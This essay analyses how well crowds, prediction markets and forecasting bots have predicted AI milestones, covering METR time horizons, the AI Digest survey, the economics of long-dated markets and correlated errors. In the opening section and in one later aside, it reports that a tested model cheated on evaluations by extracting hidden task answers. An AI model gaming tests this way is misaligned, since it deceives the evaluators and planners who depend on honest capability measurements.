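METR's measure has become less reliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) declined to rely on any figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often, for example by extracting a task's hidden answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's estimated 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

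METR published a further update in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks to the original set and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Better tasks make the measure more useful, but they can also change the figure for a model that hasn't changed. The accuracy of April's forecasts of the 80% horizon therefore depended partly on which tasks METR would use in December, though the forecasters didn't know this.

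### The AI Digest surveys

At the start of 2025, AI Digest, an online publication about AI, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecast of 421 forecasters with the results. Forecasters could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column gives the share of these intervals that contained it.

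| Question | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; the human baseline scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
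| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

This is the best record of any crowd here. Two of the five benchmark medians were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The benchmark intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average, close to the intended 80%. That average slightly overstates the crowd's accuracy, for two reasons. Only about a third of respondents gave usable intervals, and Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after first publishing the analysis, so the 86% may refer to the old figure.

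The forecasters were an unusual group. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. That optimism probably helped them avoid the underestimates of earlier crowds. They also had to forecast only a year ahead, and several of the benchmarks already had a trend they could extend. But within the group, people who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected them later.

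The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, but this was partly luck. During the survey, news came out that OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. People who answered before the news were about 30% too low, and people who answered after it were about 10% too high. These errors largely cancelled out, as they are supposed to in averaging, but the organisers hadn't planned to survey people both before and after surprising news.

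The revenue forecast was the least accurate. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. The survey also gave them an outdated starting figure, though tripling the correct one would still have produced a forecast of $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge accuracy well.

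People who expected even faster progress didn't always do better. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project, reports that two of the project's members did worst on RE-Bench and a third on SWE-bench Verified, in each case because they predicted too much progress. The post also invited people to a second survey, which closed in January 2026 and covers the end of that year. An early sign comes from one person's separate forecasts. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January forecast of the 50% time horizon already looked clearly too low by early March.

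### What the markets expected

Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* is a small play-money market on the 50% horizon. In September 2025, when the record was GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes, its prices implied a median just under 12 hours and a 30% chance of 16 hours or more. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so the market's forecast was too low, but not badly. According to the market's description, 12 hours would mean doubling every 5.3 months, so its traders expected faster progress than the LEAP experts did seven months later.

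By February 2026, Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* priced a horizon of more than 16 hours by the end of the year at 71% and one of more than 24 hours at 34%. Both markets could be hard to settle. An estimate of "at least 16 hours" doesn't show whether the horizon is above or below 24, and The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks at the time were 16 hours or longer.

Real-money contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket would be a better test, but only if someone scored the AI contracts separately. Broad calibration studies are not a substitute, because forecasts can be well calibrated over a million questions and still poorly calibrated on a few hundred about AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Forecasts generally matched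 how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### A median that moves

While AI systems were beating forecasts on benchmarks, the Metaculus community pushed back its well-known forecast of when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. In August 2025 the median date was April 2027, and in July 2026 it was August 2028.

Part of a 16-month shift in the median date can happen without forecasters changing their minds. Suppose a milestone that hasn't arrived yet has the same chance of arriving each month, and the median wait is 20 months. If 11 months pass without it, the median wait is still 20 months, so the median date is 11 months later. On Metaculus, the wait grew from 20 months to 25. Only those five extra months would need another explanation, such as new evidence, different forecasters or a stricter reading of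 the question.

Nobody can score the old forecast yet either. Its median of April 2027 means a 50% chance that the milestone arrives by then. A later arrival wouldn't by itself show that the forecast was poorly calibrated, because calibrated medians turn out too early half the time.

Repeated revisions in one direction would suggest that forecasters are updating too slowly. If they can predict that they will give a deadline a lower probability next year, they should lower the probability now. One change over 11 months doesn't show such a pattern.

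The later date is also compatible with fast progress on benchmarks. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, AI systems did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked the systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. A forecaster could reasonably raise their forecast for the next coding score and also move their date for a general system later.

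### Shared mistakes and poor pooling

Pooled forecasts of AI milestones have been wrong both because the answers were combined poorly and because nearly all the forecasters made the same mistake. An organiser can fix the first problem by combining the same answers differently, but no average will fix the second.

The Olympiad forecast looks like a shared mistake. The superforecasters gave the gold-level result a 2.3% chance and the experts gave it 8.6%, so any weighted average lies between those figures. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 would have made the forecast worse, lowering even the experts' 8.6% to 2.8%. The first-year MATH forecast was similar, since Hypermind's crowd, Lifland and Samotsvety all underestimated the chance of high scores. So was the revenue forecast, where respondents extended the same growth rate. In each case, forecasters probably relied on the same recent history,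 which contained nothing like the jump that followed.

Other errors were specific to one crowd or one method. Hypermind missed on MMLU in 2023 while Metaculus did not, which suggests that the choice of forecasters mattered. On Metaculus's yes-or-no questions, weighting forecasters by their track records and extremizing lowered the Brier score from 0.207 to 0.182, so part of the community's error came from how Metaculus had pooled the forecasts.

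But the same treatment slightly worsened the forecasts of dates and quantities, from 0.096 to 0.103. One of the review's authors later explained that the community had been overconfident on its worst questions of this kind, and that extremizing had made this worse. Many AI milestone questions are about dates or scores, so an organiser who tunes the correction on yes-or-no questions and then applies it to dates could make the forecast worse.

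Reporting only a median also hides useful disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. If so, averaging the experts' full distributions would give one with a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a typical expert, with more probability on surprising outcomes. On LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, the median expert expected 33% by 2030, but a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%. The centre of the forecast was too low, and a pooled distribution would have shown that minority view without moving the centre much.

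I think most of the big misses happened because forecasters made the same mistakes, and pooling explains much of the difference between a mediocre record and a decent one. AI Digest's crowd, which did best on benchmarks, used a plain median. Its members had different expectations of AI from the other crowds, and they were forecasting only a year ahead.

### Linked questions about AI

None of these projects forecast the same AI milestones both with and without links between questions, so we can't tell from their records whether links would have helped. SciCast didn't run that comparison for AI either.

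Some projects have collected linked forecasts about AI, but most of the questions have not resolved yet. In a Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 worried and sceptical participants, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The questions they chose as most likely to change their minds will resolve by 2030.

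The 2022 tournament suggests that an organiser can't avoid this wait by trusting whoever did best on short-term questions. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, and the most accurate forecasters held views across the range.

The AI Digest survey shows why linking AI questions could mislead. Its forecasters came close on several benchmarks but were far too low on revenue. If a market had linked benchmarks to revenue using the forecasters' beliefs about how much revenue a given level of performance would bring, it could have updated its revenue forecast on accurate benchmark information and still been much too low.

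AI forecasting systems may provide a test sooner, since they can answer large numbers of both ordinary and conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried them on both about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on the conditional ones. They have since matched or beaten the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and the Institute is preparing a new benchmark for conditional ones. The benchmark will measure how well AI systems judge the link between two questions, but not whether that link improves their other forecasts.

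## What calibrated forecasts of AI milestones require

Most AI forecasts that can be scored so far looked only a year or two ahead. Planners also ask about milestones five or ten years away, and a crowd's forecasts that far ahead can be badly calibrated even if its members judge the technology well. Traders may have no reason to correct a price they all think is wrong, and the test named in a question may have changed by the deadline.

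### Prices that nobody corrects

Suppose a contract pays a dollar in ten years if AI reaches some milestone by then. A risk-neutral trader, who cares only about her expected profit, thinks the chance of that is 50%. The exchange pays no interest, and she needs a return of 5% a year because she could earn that elsewhere. A dollar invested at 5% grows to 1.05¹⁰, or $1.63, in ten years, so an expected 50 cents then is worth $0.50/1.63, or about 30.7 cents, today.

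She therefore buys "yes" only if it costs less than 30.7 cents. "No" is worth the same to her and costs a dollar minus the price of "yes", so she buys it only when "yes" costs more than 69.3 cents. At any price in between, she does nothing. The market could therefore stay at 35% or 65% for years even if every trader in it thought the probability was 50%.

More generally, a trader who believes the probability is q, and needs a return of r a year for T years, stays out whenever the price p satisfies

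q/(1 + r)ᵀ < p < 1 − (1 − q)/(1 + r)ᵀ.

The width of this no-trade range is 1 − 1/(1 + r)ᵀ, whatever the trader believes. For an unlikely event, nearly all of the range lies above the trader's probability. The table assumes that the trader requires a return of 5% a year. In the middle column, the exchange pays 3.5% a year on the value of the position, so the price has to rise by only about 1.5% a year to give her that return.

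| Years to closing | Believes 50%, no interest | Believes 50%, 3.5% interest | Believes 5%, no interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.476–0.524 | 0.493–0.507 | 0.048–0.095 |
| 2 | 0.454–0.546 | 0.485–0.515 | 0.045–0.138 |
| 5 | 0.392–0.608 | 0.464–0.536 | 0.039–0.256 |
| 10 | 0.307–0.693 | 0.431–0.569 | 0.031–0.417 |

A ten-year contract on something everyone considers a 5% chance could thus trade at 40 cents without attracting any sellers. Fees and dislike of risk would further widen the range of prices that traders leave uncorrected. A trader who expects the price to rise from 40 to 45 cents within a year can avoid the long wait by buying now and selling at that point. But she is then betting on what other traders will do, and they have the same reasons to stay out.

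Some exchanges do pay interest. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to customers in the United States whose average balance is at least $250. Interactive Brokers, which offers contracts from an exchange called ForecastEx, advertises 3.13% on the contracts' market value. Polymarket pays 4%, but only in markets it selects. It says the payments are meant to keep long-term prices accurate, yet the 13 events on its list in March 2026 all concerned elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine. A long-dated AI contract there would have earned no interest and so would have had the full no-trade range.

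In a real example from Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*, a contract on the Seattle Seahawks winning the next Super Bowl cost 10.5 cents on Polymarket, where it earned no interest, and 8.5 cents on Kalshi. A "no" contract on Polymarket cost 89.5 cents and, if Kalshi's price was right, had an expected payout of 91.5 cents nine months later. That is a gain of 2.2%, less than the 3.3% or so that US government debt would have earned over the same period at the 4.4% annual rate quoted in the post.

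The same post, by a founder building tools for such traders, attributes thin trading to the lack of interest payments. About $30,000 would have bought every "no" contract on offer in the Seahawks market. In the 2028 presidential election market, which does pay interest, it took about $600,000 to move the favourite's price by a tenth of a percentage point. Presidential elections would attract more money even without interest payments, so the comparison doesn't show how much the payments contribute.

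Combinatorial markets have the same no-trade range, because a trader still pays now and collects later. Using one stake for several bets reduces the cost of waiting, and links between questions also help. If R, the automated researcher, were ten years away and H, the eight-hour milestone, were one year away, H would have a much narrower no-trade range. A trader with news about H could then bet on H, and the market would update the forecast for R. The conditional forecasts would still go uncorrected, because a bet on R given H ties up money for as long as a bet on R.

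Polls avoid the problem altogether. To a forecaster who could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a reward paid in ten years is worth 61% as much as one paid now. That discount is the same whatever probability she states, so she still does best by stating the one she believes. But the delay gives her less reason to work hard on her answer.

### Bets on events that change the value of money

Interest is no help if a milestone would change what money is worth to the people betting on it. Imagine a trader who gives R a 50% chance and thinks a dollar would be worth half as much to her if R happened, perhaps because she owns shares in AI companies and would already be rich. Ignoring the wait, her expected gain from buying "yes" at price p is

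0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − p) − 0.5 × p,

which is positive only if p is below one-third. Above one-third she would rather buy "no". If every trader were like her, the price would settle at 33% although they all believed 50%.

If traders give an event probability q, and a dollar is worth w times as much to them if it happens as if it doesn't, the price settles at qw/(qw + 1 − q). For a catastrophe that leaves nobody to collect, w is zero and so is the price. But w can also be greater than one. A programmer who expects to lose his job if the event happens might value a dollar twice as much afterward, and a market of such programmers would price a 50% chance at 67%. An organiser who doesn't know whether traders expect the event to leave them better or worse off can't tell which way to correct the price.

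Cash prizes distort polls in the same way. If her prize depended on her Brier score, the trader in the first example would maximise its expected value to her by stating a probability of one-third. An organiser can avoid this by paying people a fee for taking part and publishing their records. However, a reputation for accuracy may also matter less after an event that changes everything else. The effect is probably small for H and most other milestones of the next few years.

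### Results that depend on the test set-up

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an AI system copes with unfamiliar game-like environments. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. The Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserved its internal reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work.

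The choice of harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none. It also says the 99.9% score spread, including through TNW's own coverage, alongside the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness.

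The question "Will an AI system score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" has two defensible answers, depending on which harness the judge accepts. A forecaster who said 80% would get a Brier score of 0.04 if the judge ruled yes and 0.64 if the judge ruled no. Forecasters who knew the system's score under each harness in advance, but not which score would count, should have said 50%. Such forecasts could be perfectly calibrated over many questions and still give a planner no information about AI.

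This affects each pooling method differently. Market traders bet money on the exact wording, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* complains that some exploit rules that don't match what a question is plainly meant to ask. People in a poll may answer the question they think the organiser meant. If half of them have one harness in mind and half the other, their average mixes forecasts of two different events.

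Question writers usually avoid ambiguity by naming the measure's version, the test set-up, the source, and someone to decide the outcome if the source fails. A question tied to one set-up, such as the Standard harness, stays clear, but it could resolve "no" in a year when every company used something better. Where the difference matters, an organiser can ask about both set-ups and report the two forecasts separately.

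Some questions are never resolved. Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems, according to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*. In an early 2026 Metaculus tournament, 30 of 327 questions, or 9%, were annulled. If each question has an independent 8% chance of being annulled, a chain of three linked questions has a 22% chance of losing at least one.

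Annulments can also make a poor record look good. Suppose a crowd gives 30% to each of 100 milestones, and 38 happen. Eight of the 38 happen so fast that the benchmark's owners retire it before the deadline, and the organiser annuls those questions. Of the remaining 92 questions, 30 (33%) resolve "yes", so the crowd looks well calibrated. An organiser should therefore publish the annulled questions, the forecasts on them and the reason for each annulment.

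Some yes-or-no contracts on Polymarket can settle unclear cases by splitting the dollar between the two sides. If traders think a milestone has a 5% chance but expect an even split one time in ten, "yes" is worth 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 9.5 cents, nearly double the 5 cents that the milestone's probability alone would imply.

A judge can also record the wrong answer. Bosse and colleagues, who work with FutureSearch, had AI agents resolve their questions. An expert checked 100 of the resolutions and found four mistakes, and the team put the error rate at about 5%. Such errors matter most for confident forecasts. If events have a true probability of 1% and a judge records 5% of outcomes wrongly, the judge would report "yes" 5.9% of the time (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05). A crowd that correctly forecast 1% would then seem to have underestimated the probability about sixfold.

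Careful checking took Bosse and colleagues an average of 13 minutes per question, which is practical for a few dozen AI milestones. Their automated questions had an estimated annulment rate of 4%, lower than Metaculus's. But the sample had only three failures, and the 95% interval of 1.1% to 8.4% includes Metaculus's rate. In two of the failures, the source named in the question didn't publish the necessary data. In the third, a government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Questions that rely on METR's page could also fail if the data they need isn't published.

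In a linked system, resolving one question incorrectly can make the forecasts for others worse. If H happens but METR never measures the model responsible, the market may settle H as "no" and move the forecast for R from 0.26 to 0.1, when it should have moved to 0.5. Until traders correct it, this error adds 0.16 to R's expected Brier score, whereas leaving the forecast at 0.26 would have added 0.058.

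### Fifty questions can be worth five

The outcomes of AI questions tend to go the same way, so an organiser checking a crowd's calibration has less evidence than the number of questions suggests. An error here is the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the forecast. If n errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Independent errors would give σ²/n. The n related questions therefore carry as much information about the crowd's average error as

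n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 50 milestone questions and a correlation of 0.2, this effective sample is 50/(1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 4.6. More questions of the same kind barely help, since the effective sample can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five here. A thousand would still be worth only 4.98.

Suppose a crowd gives each of the 50 milestones a 30% chance and half of them happen. If the questions were independent, the standard error of the observed share would be 6.5 percentage points, and a 20-point miss would be strong evidence that the crowd's forecasts were too low. But with an effective sample size of 4.6, the standard error is about 21 points, so a perfectly calibrated crowd could easily miss by that much.

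The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, and a lower one would be less damaging. At 0.05, the 50 questions would count as about 14 independent ones. But FutureSearch estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one, and even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce 1,000 questions to the equivalent of about 91.

Shared outcomes also make individual track records misleading. In another invented example, half of a panel expects rapid progress and gives each of 50 milestones 80%, while the other half expects slow progress and gives each 20%. If progress is rapid and 40 of the milestones happen, the first group has a Brier score of 0.16 and the second 0.52. Although these scores cover 50 questions, the first group may have made only one good guess, about the pace of AI. If both groups give the same probabilities for the next 50 milestones, but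 progress slows and only ten happen, their scores swap.

This hurts any method that rewards past success. An organiser who gives all the weight to the first group will forecast 80% in the next round. That scores 0.16 if rapid progress continues and 0.52 if it doesn't, while the simple average of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The first group's forecast therefore has a better expected score than the simple average only if rapid progress has more than a 75% chance of continuing. A market automatically gives more weight to past winners, because the traders who guessed the pace correctly now have more money to bet. An extremizing factor fitted to those 50 results would also reflect that single guess. Among the crowds with known results on AI, the optimistic readers of AI Digest may have done well on benchmarks partly through the same kind of luck.

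One remedy is to give related questions less weight. Metaculus did this for some questions in its 2026 tournament to offset correlated outcomes. It made little difference to the top of the ranking, where the same ten entrants finished without the weights and only two of them changed places. But the tournament's questions ranged from elections to petrol prices, so they had much less in common than questions about 50 AI benchmarks would.

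An organiser of AI questions can gain more by spreading them over several years, since the pace of progress may surprise people again each year. Asking forecasters directly how fast they expect AI to improve also helps. The organiser can then check whether someone who got the pace right was also good at saying which milestones would come first. In the example, everyone in the first group gave the same forecast for all 50 questions, so they showed no ability to tell which milestones would come first.

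### How links spread an error

Links between questions can make these problems worse. When the probability of H changes and the conditional forecasts stay the same, R changes by

change in P(H) × (P(R given H) − P(R given not H)).

If traders believe a false rumour and push H from 0.4 to 0.8, R moves by 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. In the earlier licensing example, L had a 40% chance if R happened and 10% if it didn't, so L moves by 0.16 × 0.3, or 0.048. The error shrinks at every step because no link is perfect, so long chains of questions are fairly safe.

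An error in a question with many direct links does more damage. If ten later milestones depend on H just as R does, the false rumour adds 0.16 to H's expected Brier score and about 0.026 to the score of each of the ten, or about 0.42 in total. In separate polls, people forecasting those ten might never have heard the rumour. METR's time horizon is the natural candidate for a question with so many links, and cheating by the models METR tests has already made it harder to measure.

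If the rumour had been true, the same links would have improved all ten forecasts, because links spread good information as readily as errors. But they also make the forecasts right or wrong together, which reduces the effective sample size and makes it harder to tell whether the links are sound. As a check, an organiser can keep a small unlinked poll on the same milestones. If all ten linked forecasts jump while the poll doesn't move, somebody should investigate the common cause before a planner acts on the change.

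### More links than people can judge

Linked questions require someone to estimate the links between milestones and keep those estimates up to date. Fifty milestones form 1,225 pairs. Each pair needs at least two conditional forecasts, one assuming that the earlier event happens and one assuming that it doesn't, for a total of at least 2,450. McCaslin and colleagues allowed 20 minutes for a careful answer, and at that rate one person would need about 817 hours to make 2,450 forecasts.

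Automated forecasters, or bots, could do this work much more cheaply. Each is usually a general-purpose language model inside software that searches for news and combines several of the model's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. At that price, all 2,450 conditional forecasts would cost $19,600. Updating them weekly would cost about $1 million a year, which is a lot for most organisers, but they could update only the pairs affected by the news.

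Cheap forecasts are useful only if they are accurate, and two comparisons from 2026 bear on that.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared bots with its Pro Forecasters, whom it chooses for their forecasting records on the site. The spring 2026 tournament drew 173 bots. Metaculus ranked them on questions that the professionals didn't see, then compared a team of the best ten bots with a team of ten professionals on 99 other questions. The professionals' forecasts were private, so the bots couldn't copy them. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

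The comparison scored each question as 100 × ln(bots' probability/professionals' probability), using the probabilities they gave to the outcome that occurred. Metaculus reports that the bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. If the professionals had given the right answer 70%, the average would correspond to 69.1% for the bots, with an interval from 66.7% to 71.7%. A year earlier the bots scored −20, equivalent to 57% against the professionals' 70%.

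This is good evidence that the bots have come close to a team of skilled people on this kind of question, because the teams were chosen fairly and neither knew the outcomes. It doesn't show that the bots are equal to the professionals, who did better on 64% of the questions, although the bots' wins tended to be larger. Nine of the ten professionals also finished above every individual bot. All the questions closed within a few months, and too few were about AI to judge the bots on AI milestones alone.

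The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) has weaker evidence for its claim. The leading system came from Cassi AI, and a test of whether its accuracy differed from the superforecasters' gave p = 0.41. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, p was between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these differences is statistically significant, which could be because the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate or because the data are too noisy to show a difference.

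The superforecasters and the newer systems also answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it has to adjust for how hard each set of questions was. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an early leader, answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so the benchmark compared them through other models that had answered both sets. The Institute acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

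Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas the company's own teams discuss and revise theirs. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the trials of team polls support this point. It also cites the large leads that professionals held in Metaculus's contests, but the spring result has made that evidence out of date.

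Entrants to ForecastBench can copy the market prices they see, which is the bigger difficulty for an organiser who wants links. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and that it had submitted 26 of the 122 prices unchanged. No exchange quotes a price for R given H, so a bot asked for that link has no price to copy. AI systems also did worse on conditional questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier trial.

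Many of the bots' answers to conditional questions will also go unscored because the conditions won't be met, and the bots have no track record yet on events ten years away. Astral Codex Ten, though enthusiastic, concedes that there is less evidence about long-term and truly strange events, and the arrival of an automated researcher would be both.

### When every model makes the same mistake

A thousand bots, each as good as a superforecaster, would not together be as good as a thousand superforecasters, because pooling works by cancelling errors and bots probably share many of theirs. They learn from much of the same text, often search the same news, and many run on the same underlying model. When Metaculus surveyed the makers of bots in its spring tournament, all ten of the best-placed respondents outside Metaculus reported using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later model in that series, and nine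 used GPT-5.4.

The formula for related questions also applies to related forecasters. If the errors of any two bots had a correlation of 0.8, ten bots would be equivalent to 1.22 independent ones, and all 173 would be equivalent to 1.25. Metaculus's results show a somewhat similar pattern. Its best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2, with no clear gain after the second member. Larger teams did worse because, as Metaculus notes, each new member was a weaker forecaster. The differences between the small teams are well within the noise, so the results are consistent with shared errors but don't prove them.

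Agreement between bots is therefore weak evidence that they are right. On the common-cold question, a second company's system gave 8.8%, close to FutureSearch's 7%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Astral Codex Ten found this encouraging. The superforecaster's answer is more reassuring than the second bot's, since she didn't share the bots' training. On a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, the two systems gave 1% and 2.2%. If both had learned from the same commentary that such treaties are unrealistic, they would agree this closely even if the commentary were wrong.

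An organiser with enough resolved questions can correct a simple shared bias, such as the overestimates of "yes" that Bosse and colleagues found. A mistaken shared belief about the pace of AI is much harder to detect, since it might take years to get the equivalent of five independent results. It would also affect every link, so all 2,450 conditional forecasts could lean the same way and still obey the rules of probability. Coherence adjustment would not correct them. Extremizing would make the forecasts more confident because the bots agree, pushing them further in the wrong direction.

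*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was less accurate than prices on busy prediction markets, but averaging its forecasts with those prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. The system's errors must therefore have differed at least partly from the market's. That independence may not last if bots do more of the trading. Astral Codex Ten reports a founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If such accounts are accurate and common, prices will increasingly reflect the same few models, and averaging a bot's forecast with a market price will partly mean averaging a model's forecast with itself.

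Organisers can reduce shared errors by choosing bots for their differences as well as their scores. The highest-placed bot with public code in Metaculus's tournament combined several models and included xAI's Grok because Grok's errors tended to differ from the other models'. Organisers can check how often two bots miss in the same direction on resolved questions. It also makes sense to hide market prices and other bots' forecasts from each bot until it has answered.

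Bots may be most useful for deciding which links people should spend time on. They could make rough estimates for all 1,225 pairs and rank the pairs by value of information, the measure McCaslin and colleagues used. Each person could then spend 20 minutes on each of the top 50, or about 17 hours in total. This ranking would miss any link that every bot overlooked, so a few of the 50 should come at random from the rest of the list.
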